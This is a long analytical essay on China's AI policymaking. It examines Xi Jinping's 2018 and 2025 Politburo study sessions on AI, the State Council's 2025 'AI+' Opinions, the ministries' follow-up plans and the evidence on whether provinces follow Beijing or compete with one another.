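# Xi's Politburo study sessions on AI and China's 2025 "AI+" initiative: central coordination or local and corporate initiative?

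## What did Xi tell the Politburo about AI in 2018 and 2025?

China's Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party, has held two study sessions on artificial intelligence, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, chaired and spoke at both. In August 2025 the State Council, China's central government, issued the "AI+" Opinions, a directive on spreading AI through the economy, society and government. Observers disagree about what this attention from the top achieves. One view is that Beijing directs AI development, with the leadership setting the course and ministries, provinces and companies carrying it out as parts of one effort. The other is that Beijing names a goal and everyone else acts for their own reasons. Mayors want investment and promotion, companies want subsidies and customers, and their actions may resemble a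 plan even though no one coordinated them.

New plans, funds and industrial parks are likely to follow a Xi speech whether Beijing directs AI development or only names goals, so they are weak evidence for either view. Better evidence comes from cases where a province or a company has an interest that conflicts with what Beijing asked for. A province will give way if Beijing is directing it, but if Beijing only names goals, the province will take the money and do roughly what it already wanted to do.

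### From the Politburo down to companies

The Politburo is a party body, and its decisions reach the economy through several other institutions. The State Council, led by the premier, turns the party's line into national plans and policy directives called "opinions". Ministries then write the detailed rules and run programmes. The main ones for AI are the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The 31 provincial-level governments write their own plans and fund much of what those plans contain. Companies are last in the chain, and they respond to customers and competitors as well as to officials.

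The party ties these levels together by appointing the provincial leaders, a few of whom sit on the Politburo. At a session in January 2023 that had no outside lecturer, the party secretaries of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong were among the members who spoke about the fields and regions they run, according to *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, People's Daily Online's table of the current Politburo's sessions. So some of the people who must carry out a policy hear it first-hand. But at each level someone still has to turn general phrases into particular projects, and has some discretion in doing so.

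China's basic plan for AI predates both sessions. In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), with goals up to 2030. It set output targets of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1,000 billion by 2030 for the core AI industry, a loosely defined sector of firms that sell AI itself. The 2020 and 2030 targets imply growth of a little over 20% a year. Because these are national totals that don't specify which province or company is to produce what, a governor could take them as an order or as an opportunity.

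### What a study session can do

A study session (集体学习, "collective study") is a Politburo meeting on one subject. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, introduced the format soon after he became general secretary in 2002, according to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology. A session lasts about two hours. Most of that goes to a lecture, typically by an academic, and Xi speaks after the discussion. In notes to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Ben Murphy puts the frequency under Xi at roughly one every six weeks. (The current Politburo is slower: it reached its 27th session in July 2026, which makes one every seven or eight weeks since October 2022.)

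Party officials choose the lecturer for a study session and revise the lecture with him until it fits the leader's priorities. A professor who spoke on historical materialism in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. ChinaTalk's contributor concludes that a session usually settles and broadcasts views the leader already holds, and seldom introduces new policy. In 2007, the scholar Yiyi Lu listed similar uses for the format: sending signals to lower officials, forging consensus among the leaders, advancing policy and improving the leaders' image. DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, quotes Lu's list in the introduction to its *Translation* (2018) of the first AI session.

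The public learns about these study sessions from readouts, the summaries that the state news agency Xinhua publishes afterwards. Neither of the two AI readouts gives a sum of money, a deadline, or a responsible ministry, so officials would have to get those details from another document.

Such a document sometimes follows a study session. In 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidance on blockchain, or shared digital ledgers, that quoted a 2019 session. ChinaTalk also cites a July 2023 session on the governance of military affairs, after which the leadership purged the armed forces and ousted nine generals that December. The blockchain case is better evidence because the quotation links the policy to the speech, although a ministry can quote Xi to lend authority to something it already wanted. The purge is linked to the July session only by the order of events,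 and investigators may have been at work well before then.

That the signal gets through is easier to show. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*, published within days of the April 2025 session, described provincial leaders scrambling to show alignment with priorities that were "not-so-new". The consultancy Trivium China expected more than declarations. In Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), its analysts forecast a wave of central and local support, and warned that overenthusiastic local officials would "blindly back local champions" with little regard for their prospects. On that forecast Xi's signal is strong and the coordination is poor. (By July 2025 Xi was publicly complaining about provinces that all piled into the same industries.)

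### The two readouts side by side

| | 31 October 2018 | 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Current state and trends of AI development | Strengthening the development and supervision of AI |
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Technology to master | "Critical and core technologies", none named | High-end chips and foundational software |
| Wording that suits central direction | Cadres at all levels must "strengthen overall coordination" | The new whole-nation system; overall planning of computing power |
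| Wording that suits initiative from below | A path "guided by demand and driven by the market" | An innovation system "led by enterprises" |
| Risks | "Potential risks", to be analysed and prevented | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; monitoring, early warning, emergency response |
| Other countries | Rivals in a technological competition | Rivals, and also partners, above all in the Global South |

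In 2018 Xi compared AI to a "lead goose", the bird at the head of the formation, because progress in AI would pull other technologies and industries along. He wanted China to hold the core technologies "in our own hands" and applications to follow demand and the market. He closed the speech by ordering cadres to study the technology, coordinate, increase policy support and "form work synergies". This order was a rather weak instrument of central control, because it told officials to coordinate but did not appoint a coordinator.

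The 2025 readout opens with a phrase that carries much more history, the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制). The party uses the older term, "whole-nation system", for efforts such as the atomic bomb programme and Olympic sport, in which the state assigned the people and materials. In the new version, the state still concentrates national resources on chosen technologies but uses markets and companies to do the work. CSET translates the term as "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", which loses most of that history. A few paragraphs later in the readout, Xi calls for an innovation system led by enterprises.

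Xi's directive language and his market language apply to different parts of AI. In both years his most directive wording concerns core technologies, and in 2025 also computing infrastructure. He mentions the market and enterprises when he turns to products, applications and the upgrading of industry. This suggests that the leadership wants to direct some parts of AI and leave others largely to companies, so Beijing may direct chips more closely than hospital software.

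The 2025 readout omits the 2018 order to cadres and instead lists policy tools: intellectual property, taxes and public spending, government procurement, the opening of facilities, and finance for science and technology. It also omits a long 2018 passage on elder care, schools, smart cities and public security, though the State Council returned to such uses in the AI+ Opinions. These changes could mark a shift from exhorting officials to using policy tools, though the evidence is weak because the readout is a summary that Xinhua edited and it gives no amounts for the tools.

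Xi also told the 2025 session that "top-level design", the party's phrase for planning from the centre, was complete, and that China must "face disparities head-on". The first remark presents the leadership's view that Beijing directs AI development. But it is about plans, and provinces and companies can still have other ideas.

### How specialists read the 2025 session

Shortly after the April session, DigiChina's *Forum* published specialists' replies to the question of what was new in it. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, took the whole-nation phrase as the key to the strategy. In Loke's account, the government supplies organisation and resources but accepts that the market delivers breakthroughs. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Beijing worked on market reform and wider access to computing power and data, rather than putting its main resources behind a few chosen companies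 in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Loke expects the state to keep a "pivotal but measured role". This position falls between central coordination and local and corporate initiative, and it fits the 2025 wording well. It fits 2018 a little less well, because Xi then called for fostering AI enterprises with "major driving and stimulating effects", which sounds more like a search for champions.

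Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the passage on chips and foundational software as a direct response to American technology controls, and to a fear of falling behind that the leadership probably regards as existential. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. The readout doesn't mention generative AI, large language models or agents, let alone AGI, and Zheng Nanning specializes in computer vision and pattern recognition, outside the areas that were then booming. The texts partly support both readings. Xi already wanted core technologies in Chinese hands in 2018, four years before Washington's broad chip controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot have created that wish. But he named chips in 2025, which he had not done in 2018.

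Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute is less sure that the leadership's silence on AGI means indifference. Xi asked for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research, and Costigan thinks Beijing would tacitly support AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. ChinaTalk's contributor found the session ambiguous on AGI, because it gave AGI no special emphasis but included plans for computing power and data that would also help efforts to build it.

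Contributors to the DigiChina forum disagreed most sharply about safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" was Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date, and took the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response as a sign of "imminent regulatory action". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, agreed that the word "unprecedented" was new at this level and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document, but they saw no change of direction. The demand that AI be "safe, reliable, and controllable" dates from the 2018 session, and Chinese authorities had already set out similar mechanisms in 2021 ethics guidelines and in an emergency plan revised in February 2025. Standards bodies also had detailed workplans before Xi spoke, so Wagner and Zhou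 doubted that his words would speed them up.

Wagner and Zhou are more convincing about the content of the speech, since they can point to an earlier text for nearly every element. That doesn't settle whether regulators then sped up, though recent experience gave some reason to doubt it. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee, the larger body from which the Politburo is drawn, had called for a system of AI safety supervision, but nine months later ChinaTalk's contributor could find little of substance that had resulted.

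### Which came first

The dates make it hard to credit either session with what happened afterwards. The 2018 session took place 15 months after the State Council published the 2017 Plan, and officials were already carrying it out. DigiChina noted at the time that the lecturer, Gao Wen, sat on the advisory committee the government had formed for that purpose earlier in 2018. A city that opened an AI park in 2019 might have been responding to the Plan, Xi's speech or the boom in AI start-ups, and it had good reason to cite Xi in any of these cases.

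The 2025 session is just as hard to separate from other events. The start-up DeepSeek had drawn the leadership's attention with the models it released in December 2024 and January 2025. ChinaTalk's contributor points out that if officials began to prepare a session in January, three months of work would bring them to April. In that case the session was a reaction to DeepSeek's releases. The same contributor notes that the 2025 session came about two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, and that a similar gap separates the 2018 session from the victory of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, over the champion Lee Sedol. The newsletter dates that match to November 2016, but it took place in March, and the gaps are similar only with the correct date. In both cases the Politburo took up AI well after companies had shown what it could do, though two cases are too few to establish a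 pattern.

"AI+" predates the 2025 session. Premier Li Qiang announced an initiative of that name in March 2024, more than a year earlier, and agencies announced several new AI funding programmes shortly before the Politburo met. To show that a session changed anything, one would need to find a ministry, province or company that later changed course in a way that its own plans and interests did not already favour.

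### Sessions since April 2025

No later session on the published lists has AI as its topic. The table from People's Daily Online runs to the 25th session, in April 2026, but omits the 13th, from the spring of 2024. A list kept by CSIS, a Washington think tank, runs to the 27th, on 30 July 2026, but omits the 26th. Neither list shows whether the Politburo returned to AI between August and December 2026.

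Several sessions covered topics close to AI. The November 2025 session was on the governance of cyberspace. The January 2026 session was on "future industries", such as nuclear fusion and quantum computing, and Xi called for China to use its comparative advantages and proceed steadily, according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) estimates that the current Politburo had spent about a quarter of its sessions on technology, compared with about 15% between 2018 and 2023. That seems generous, because going by the titles in the People's Daily Online table, four or five of the first 24 sessions qualify, depending on whether cyberspace governance counts as technology. The July 2026 session was on defence, and Xi called for the military to use more unmanned intelligent technology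 and gradually build an "intelligentised" military system, according to Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026).

Other meetings dealt with AI more directly. On 11 February 2026 the State Council held its own study session on AI, where Li Qiang called for a "comprehensive push" in innovation, industrial growth and application, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). On 30 July, the day of the defence session, the Politburo also held a regular meeting on the economy. Its members called for deeper implementation of "AI+" and a better system for governing AI, according to Yicai's *中共中央政治局会议：扎实推进“六张网”规划建设 深入实施“人工智能+”行动* (2026).

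## What does the "AI+" document require, and who must carry it out?

The last section of the AI+ Opinions repeats Xi's 2018 call to "strengthen overall coordination" and "form work synergies", this time naming the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) as coordinator. But the Opinions contain very little that anyone could check, so the NDRC has little to hold others to.

The State Council sent the AI+ Opinions, in full *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), to every provincial-level government and ministry. It dated them 21 August and published them five days later. The first half of the document covers six fields of application: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The applications range from crop breeding and virtual teachers to public tenders, the carbon market and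 companionship for the elderly. The second half covers eight kinds of support: models, data, computing power, conditions for developing applications, open-source software, skilled people, money and law, and safety.

Nearly every item starts with a verb such as "accelerate", "promote" or "explore", and officials can easily claim to have met an instruction to "explore" something. Matt Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, found the suggestions on data, computing power and talent rather vague and largely a rehash of existing policy. If he is right, many ministries could comply by continuing their existing work.

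### Seventy per cent of what?

The Opinions set two firm-looking targets for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents, which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones, cars and home appliances. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

The document doesn't specify what its target of over 70% is a percentage of. It could be people, devices in use, devices sold in a year, or companies. *China Releases AI Plus Policy*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, interprets it as the share of people who would use such products daily. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, notes that there is no guidance on measurement. It is also unclear which products count, because the Chinese text follows "agents" with 等 ("and so on").

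Suppose that in 2027, 80% of adults in China have an AI assistant on their phones and 10% of factories run an AI agent (both figures are invented). China would beat its 70% target by ten points if officials count people, but miss it by sixty if they count factories. Phone makers have their own reasons to put AI into new models, so China could pass 70% of people with little help from the State Council. *China's next five-year bet*, from the Berlin think tank MERICS, refers to "lofty targets", but without a denominator they could just as well be easy.

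An official Chinese plan for 5G mobile networks defines this kind of target precisely, with a formula for each rate in its annex. The 85% target for personal use is the number of 5G phone users divided by the national population. The 45% target for industry is the number of large and medium-sized industrial firms that use 5G in their operations, divided by all such firms. The closest equivalent for AI is a series of national standards from 2026 that define grades of intelligence for terminals and ways to test them, according to the trade newspaper *China Electronics News* (中国电子报). These standards would help someone decide whether a phone counts toward the target, but they don't specify what total to divide by.

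Officials have said little about progress either. At a news conference on "AI+" on 3 November 2026, 14 months before the end of 2027, NDRC officials reported more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, but China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) gives no penetration rate. A *China Electronics News* article of December 2025 describes the 70% as an "optimistic estimate", which is an unusual term for something that has been ordered. Chongqing's action plan brings the 70% forward to 2026, at little risk to the city while nobody can calculate the rate.

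The older target, for the output of the core AI industry, is at least set in yuan. Xinhua reported in June 2026 that output had passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the 2017 Plan's goal for that year and already above its goal for 2030. The sector is loosely defined, so some of the growth may come from counting more firms. Even so, planners were probably not steering output very closely if it reached three times their target.

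### Five sentences on implementation

The Opinions end with a five-sentence section on implementation. The party leads throughout, and the NDRC coordinates. All regions and departments must "tailor implementation to local conditions". The remaining two sentences cover publicity and the spread of good examples.

The NDRC is a powerful agency, but it has the same administrative rank as a ministry or a province, and in China bodies of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders. It has to persuade them or get the State Council to overrule them. The Opinions give it few tools for this. They contain no budget, no quotas for provinces, no list of which ministry does what, and no penalties. They call only in general terms for more fiscal and financial support and for "patient capital", meaning money from investors willing to wait. The State Council has been more specific before. In its 2015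 opinions on "Internet Plus", an earlier campaign of similar design, it named the responsible ministries after each task.

A province would find the "AI+" document quite hard to disobey, because its governor could submit an acceptable plan whether following Beijing or pursuing a local agenda.

The State Council may not have published the whole policy. Chongqing's plan carries a note that the public version is abridged, and Beijing could likewise have circulated an unpublished division of tasks. The NDRC added some detail three days after the policy was published, when it issued a roadmap with funding, reforms and measures against "disorderly competition", as Zhu Yanran reported in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap*. The same day, Huo Fupeng, who heads an NDRC research centre, called the next one to two years a "critical window" for putting AI to use, according to Xinhua's *China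 aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025). The speed suggests that the NDRC had prepared its part well in advance.

### One phrase, from Xi's speech to a school plan

In April 2025 Xi asked for a system of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI. Four months later the State Council put the same three elements, in the same order, into item 14 of the AI+ Opinions. In April 2026 the education ministry and four other bodies included them in their plan for schools and universities. On 9 October 2026 the phrase appeared in a more senior document, the opinions of the party's Central Committee and the State Council on "new quality productive forces" (the party's term for growth from advanced technology). Xinhua published the full text.

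A line on AI from the party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) also reappears word for word in the October 2026 opinions. *实体经济和数字经济深度融合发展报告（2025）* (Cao, Ling and colleagues, 2025) quotes the line, which calls for faster innovation, breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, and a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data.

The repetition is so exact that people in several ministries must have worked from the same earlier texts and treated the leadership's wording as fixed, which means that the drafting, at least, is coordinated.

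The phrase is much less useful for learning whether anyone monitors anything. In the AI+ Opinions, the task is to "establish and improve" the warning system, which suggests that part of it already exists. In October 2026, nearly 14 months later, the task is to "build" (构建) it. The later drafters probably copied Xi's sentence, so the change of verb is weak evidence that the system had shrunk. Evidence of execution would be an office with staff, a threshold that triggers a warning, or a company that had to report an incident.

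A few texts come closer to that. In their manufacturing plan, eight central bodies promise guidelines for reporting and sharing information about AI security risks. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other departments issued trial rules on ethics reviews for AI. According to Yicai, the rules set out which work needs a review, who conducts it and how. Officials could enforce rules like these, but they cover ethics reviews rather than emergency responses.

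### The ministries' plans

The ministries have supplied much of the detail that the Opinions lack. The energy plan came first, in the NDRC's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). The most detailed is MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), whose appendix covers steel, cars, ships, drugs and many other industries in turn. MIIT and its partners dated the document 25 December 2025 and posted it on 7 January 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) followed in April. Xinhua's *China unveils measures to boost "AI plus consumption"* (2026) and *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026) describe two further plans. The software figures come from ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration*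 (2026), a weaker source that misdates a State Council meeting.

| Sector | Date | Issuers | Main numerical goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2025 | NDRC and National Energy Administration | By 2027: at least 5 specialised large models in deep use, at least 10 demonstration projects, 100 application scenarios, 100 technical standards |
| Manufacturing | 25 December 2025 | MIIT and seven others, including the NDRC | By 2027: 3 to 5 general-purpose models in deep use, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets, 500 application scenarios, 1,000 benchmark firms |
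| Education | 2 April 2026 | Education ministry and four others, including the NDRC and MIIT | None |
| Consumption | 18 June 2026 | Commerce ministry and seven others | 17 measures, but no adoption target in Xinhua's report |
| Software | October 2026 | MIIT | By 2028: AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software firms, 100 flagship agent applications |
| Urban governance | 2 December 2026 | Housing ministry and others | "A number of" flagship projects by 2030 |

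Most of these goals are counts of things that a ministry can produce or pick by itself. MIIT and its partners reach the goal of 1,000 benchmark firms when they finish the list, whether or not other manufacturers copy those firms. A "scenario" is a particular use of AI, such as spotting faults on a production line, and lists of scenarios are easy to lengthen. On 15 October 2026, MIIT published a list of more than 1,000 "high-value" scenarios in 20 industries. Yet nearly half of all "AI+" scenarios were still at the pilot stage, according to statistics Yicai reported that week.

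The plans for energy, manufacturing and schools also don't give each sector a share of the national 70% target, as one would expect if ministries were dividing a single plan among themselves. In December 2025, four months after the State Council announced the target, the eight bodies behind the manufacturing plan still listed "application monitoring and evaluation metrics" as something to set up.

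Funding is similarly loose. MIIT and its partners intend to use existing funding channels for manufacturing, along with a national AI investment fund that Yicai puts at 60 billion yuan. The commerce ministry encourages local governments to subsidise smart devices, which would also raise the penetration rate if officials count devices. The housing ministry encourages local authorities to look for venture and private capital. Whoever raises the money will have considerable influence over which projects go ahead.

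Still, some parts of the cascade go beyond wording. In the AI+ Opinions, the State Council proposed national pilot bases for AI applications, which also appear in the manufacturing plan, the education plan and the October 2026 opinions. At the November news conference, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said China would keep building them in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare, with shared computing power, models and data. A pilot base is better evidence of coordination than a phrase about risk warnings, because someone has to choose a site, pay for the machines and get companies to take part.

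### The five-year plan and the 2026 reviews

MERICS expected "AI+" to set the tone for AI policy under the 15th Five-Year Plan, and the NDRC now presents the initiative as part of its work for 2026 to 2030. The clearest numbers for the period are for capacity and output. MIIT aims, in its own five-year plan for the telecoms sector, to increase China's AI computing capacity more than fivefold between 2025 and 2030. The NDRC expects the output of six emerging industries, including chips and aerospace, to grow from nearly 6 trillion yuan to more than 10 trillion over the same years, or roughly 11% a year.

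Adoption is harder to plan. Yang Chao, of the State Council's Development Research Center, told China Daily that large AI models are not the main obstacle in manufacturing. Factories have strict requirements for data and reliability, their production lines differ, and the projects cost money. A plant manager has to solve these problems one production line at a time, and the NDRC can do little about them by coordinating ministries.

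The State Council has continued to review the work. It heard a report on AI on 29 June 2026 and another specifically on "AI+" on 16 October, at a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang. The October meeting called for more technical research, better links between suppliers and users of AI, and safety rules that differ by industry. The accounts by Yicai and National Business Daily list many new instructions from the meeting, but they don't report progress toward the 70% target or mention praise or criticism of any ministry or province. Two reviews in under four months suggest sustained interest, but they don't appear to have been audits, which would have identified who was meeting or missing the requirements.

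The October 2026 opinions on new quality productive forces are tougher than the AI+ Opinions. They pair the NDRC with the office of the party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission and make the two responsible for coordination across regions and departments and for monitoring and evaluation. Officials who cause major losses by rushing in and investing blindly face "serious" accountability. The AI+ Opinions include neither the monitoring nor the penalty. The October provisions apply to advanced industry as a whole, with AI as one item among many.

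An official who wastes a large sum on a robot park may be punished, but the document sets no penalty for doing too little. The leadership seems to worry more about too much initiative from below than too little, which would be strange if provinces and companies acted only on Beijing's orders.

### Has the NDRC's lead ended the rivalry?

Central agencies haven't always worked from a single plan on AI. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford University, described a system in which Beijing gave important guidance while ministries, companies and local governments all pursued their own interests. The plans of those years fit that description, with three agencies each taking a leading role within 19 months. The NDRC led a three-year AI plan in May 2016. The State Council put the office for carrying out the 2017 Plan in the Ministry of Science and Technology. MIIT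 then issued its own three-year plan in December 2017.

AI policymaking has looked more coordinated since August 2025. The energy, manufacturing and education plans all cite the AI+ Opinions as their basis, and the NDRC signed all three. In May 2026 the NDRC, MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, jointly issued a policy on AI agents. Each could have tried to claim this new policy area for itself, so the joint document is some evidence of coordination.

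But agencies can sign a document together and still compete for money and projects. MIIT has supported 18 pilot zones for AI, while the NDRC promotes the pilot bases. MLex's *China lays out plan to boost smart terminals, AI agents* reports an NDRC roadmap for smart terminals. The commerce ministry's consumption plan also covers these devices, as do the grading standards that MIIT launched with other departments. The agencies may be dividing the work sensibly, or each may be keeping a programme of its own.

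Another explanation for the calm is that one of the three rivals, the Ministry of Science and Technology, had already lost much of its influence. It had the central role in 2017, but in 2023, two years before the NDRC became coordinator of "AI+", the leadership shrank it and moved part of its work on industrial technology to MIIT. The ministry isn't among the eight bodies behind the manufacturing plan.

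On present evidence, the NDRC has probably got the other agencies to use a common framework, but it's doubtful that it can make any of them give up programmes or money. None of the published plans records a case in which it stopped another ministry's programme, merged two overlapping ones or moved money between them. Without such a case the answer remains unclear, because Chinese ministries seldom air their disputes in public documents.

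## Have local governments followed Beijing's plan or competed with one another?

The NDRC cannot give binding orders to provinces or ministries, and provincial leaders have stronger reasons than ministers to act independently. *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a research summary from Stanford SCCEI, reports that superiors judge provincial leaders partly on investment, industrial upgrading and tax revenue, and compare them with nearby officials. If an AI company moves from Hefei to Hangzhou, Anhui province loses jobs and tax revenue to Zhejiang, though China as a whole may be no better off. So provinces compete for the same companies, investors and engineers with tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies.

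Officials also gain from showing loyalty. A governor who puts Beijing's current slogan on a project may get central money for it and credit for obeying promptly.

Beijing also relies on local governments for ideas. In what scholars call policy experimentation, a city or province tries a policy, and the central government then stops it, lets other places test it or makes it national policy. Jinghan Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, gives the example of Wuxi, which courted entrepreneurs returning from overseas. Other cities copied the scheme, and Beijing later built a national talent policy on it. The method carries little risk for the leadership, because local governments bear the losses from failures and take the blame. Beijing may therefore be content to let a province depart from the national plan.

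### The AI plans that came before 2017

Zeng argues that the 2017 Plan largely upgraded what provinces were already doing. In 2015 and 2016, 14 provinces issued 20 AI plans, and all 14 issued more after the State Council published the 2017 Plan. Zeng judges many of the later plans to be old ones with a new label, which let officials seek central support for work they had already chosen.

The timing is less clear than this suggests. One of Zeng's examples, a Guangdong plan of February 2016, covered intelligent manufacturing, for which Beijing already had its own programmes. The central "Internet Plus" plan of 2015 also listed AI among 11 growth sectors, as Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) note in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*. Some of the 20 plans may have been responses to these earlier documents. But Zeng dates the first provincial AI plans to 2009,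 and those are harder to explain this way.

Zeng's stronger evidence is that the provinces' targets added up to more than twice the national one. The 2017 Plan set a target of 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry in 2020. Shanghai aimed for 100 billion and Sichuan for 50 billion, so these two alone would have met it. Beijing, Guangdong and Zhejiang aimed for 50 billion each, and six provinces with smaller targets aimed for a combined 44 billion, which brought the total for the 11 provinces to 344 billion. If planners had divided the national target among the provinces, the shares would have added up to about 150 billion.

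In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Jeffrey Ding separately counted at least 30 AI policies issued by more than 20 provinces by the end of 2018, with targets totaling 429 billion yuan. Khanal and colleagues reached almost the same total after estimating 2020 figures for provinces whose targets were for a different year.

| Count | Target year | Provinces with a figure | Sum of provincial targets (billion yuan) | National target (billion yuan) | Ratio |
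|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng | 2020 | 11 | 344 | 150 | 2.3 |
| Ding | 2020 | Not stated | 429 | 150 | 2.9 |
| Khanal and colleagues | 2020 | 13 | 432 | 150 | 2.9 |
| Khanal and colleagues | 2025 | 8 | 704 | 400 | 1.8 |

These are targets for what companies will produce, which a governor can announce without spending anything. They show that nobody had divided the national total among the provinces, but not that provinces spent two or three times what Beijing wanted or built twice as many AI parks as China needed.

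Zeng called the 2020 targets unrealistic, since one widely cited estimate put the whole industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019. The 2025 targets were too low by the official output figure of 1.2 trillion yuan, but there is some reason to doubt that figure. Zhejiang alone reported core AI revenue of about 680 billion yuan for 2025, according to Huanqiu's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?*. That is more than half the national figure, although Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong also have large AI industries. Zhejiang is probably counting more kinds of business than the national statisticians do.

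### Where provinces wanted something different

Khanal and colleagues collected 580 provincial AI documents from 2017 to 2022 and compared the main plans with the State Council's. The national plan mentions international competition or competitiveness 14 times and national security 8 times, while all the provincial plans together mention them 11 and 4 times. When Anhui's officials wrote about competition, they meant competition with other provinces, some of which already had AI plans.

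It wouldn't be surprising for even a very obedient governor to leave national security to Beijing, so the word counts are rather weak evidence.

Basic research is a more revealing case because local interests conflicted with Beijing's request, and the provinces mostly followed their own interests. The State Council wanted breakthroughs in AI theory, which take a long time to produce returns and may benefit other provinces as much as the one that funded them. Provincial officials wrote far more about services, applications and enterprises, and when they mentioned basic research, they usually meant applied or cutting-edge work.

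Khanal and colleagues also found that provinces with stronger economies, companies and universities tended to take longer to publish a plan. They suspect that weaker provinces copied the national text to show loyalty, while stronger ones adapted it. The pattern is loose, because although Guizhou, a poor province, took 70 days, rich Zhejiang took only 136. Seven provinces, none of them a leader in AI, still had no such plan in May 2023, almost six years after the State Council published its own. The study lists the city of Beijing as the slowest of those that did publish, at 2,123 days, but Beijing had set a target for 2020, so it must have had an earlier plan that the study didn't count.

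Guangxi, a relatively poor region on the border with Vietnam, is an exception to the pattern of weak provinces copying. It introduced 20 AI policies after its first plan, more than Guangdong or Zhejiang. Its leaders adopted the national slogan and used the policies to pursue trade and technology ties with Southeast Asia.

### Three million documents

The broadest evidence covers all industries. In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used several large language models to find industrial policies in about three million central, provincial and city documents from 2000 to 2022. They defined industrial policies as government measures that favour particular industries to change the long-term structure of the economy. The models had to quote the passages behind their answers, and the researchers checked that the quotations appeared in the documents. They found 768,387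 industrial policies, of which the central government had issued 13%, provinces 45% and cities 39%.

Those shares are weak evidence about who was in charge, although they seem to favour initiative from below. If Beijing issued one directive and all 31 provinces and 333 city-level governments obediently issued their own versions, the central government would account for 0.3% of the documents even though it had decided everything.

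To measure influence, Fang and colleagues tested whether a city was more likely to support an industry in a year when the central or provincial government also did. Before 2013 the link between central and city choices was mostly too weak to distinguish from chance. After 2013, early in Xi's rule, it became clearly positive, and the link between provinces and cities grew stronger too. Cities in provinces with more rival cities followed their superiors more closely, which suggests that competition for promotion can make officials more obedient. (Citations of central policies also rose after 2013, though they slipped a little after 2018.)

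The researchers allowed for differences between cities, industries and years, but a boom in one industry can still lead Beijing and many mayors to support it in the same year without any of them following the others. So neither the trend since 2013, which supports the case for central direction, nor the 13%, which supports the case against it, is conclusive.

Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, avoid part of the problem by tracing where each policy began. They followed 115,679 policies of all kinds from 2004 to 2020 and found that 82% of those in local governments' portfolios had started locally. Central officials never explicitly took up about three quarters of these local policies. But the top-down share has risen by 40% since 2013, and local governments now copy the details of central policies more than twice as much as before. Luo and colleagues attribute the change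 to promotions, which used to go to officials who pioneered policies and now go to those who carry out Beijing's.

That is probably the best evidence that Beijing can change local behaviour by changing the rewards. But top-down industrial policies suited local conditions less well and did less for industrial growth. Neither study isolates AI, and both end before the "AI+" campaign.

### Who started "AI+"?

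Local governments used the "AI+" label for years before the State Council made it a national initiative. Hope (2025), in *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*, traces the label to a 2019 Shanghai pilot zone covering manufacturing, daily life and transport, and to the city of Beijing's 2020 plans for "AI+health" and "AI+government affairs". The label reached the national government's annual work report in 2024. Hope presents this as a typical case of the central government adopting local experiments.

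This account is reasonable, but the influence ran in both directions. Hope's own chronology begins with a 2016 central plan that combined AI with "Internet Plus". Guangdong acted after some central steps and before others. A provincial office there published a list of 30 types of "AI+" use on 19 April 2025, a year after the premier had announced the initiative, but six days before the Politburo session and four months before the AI+ Opinions.

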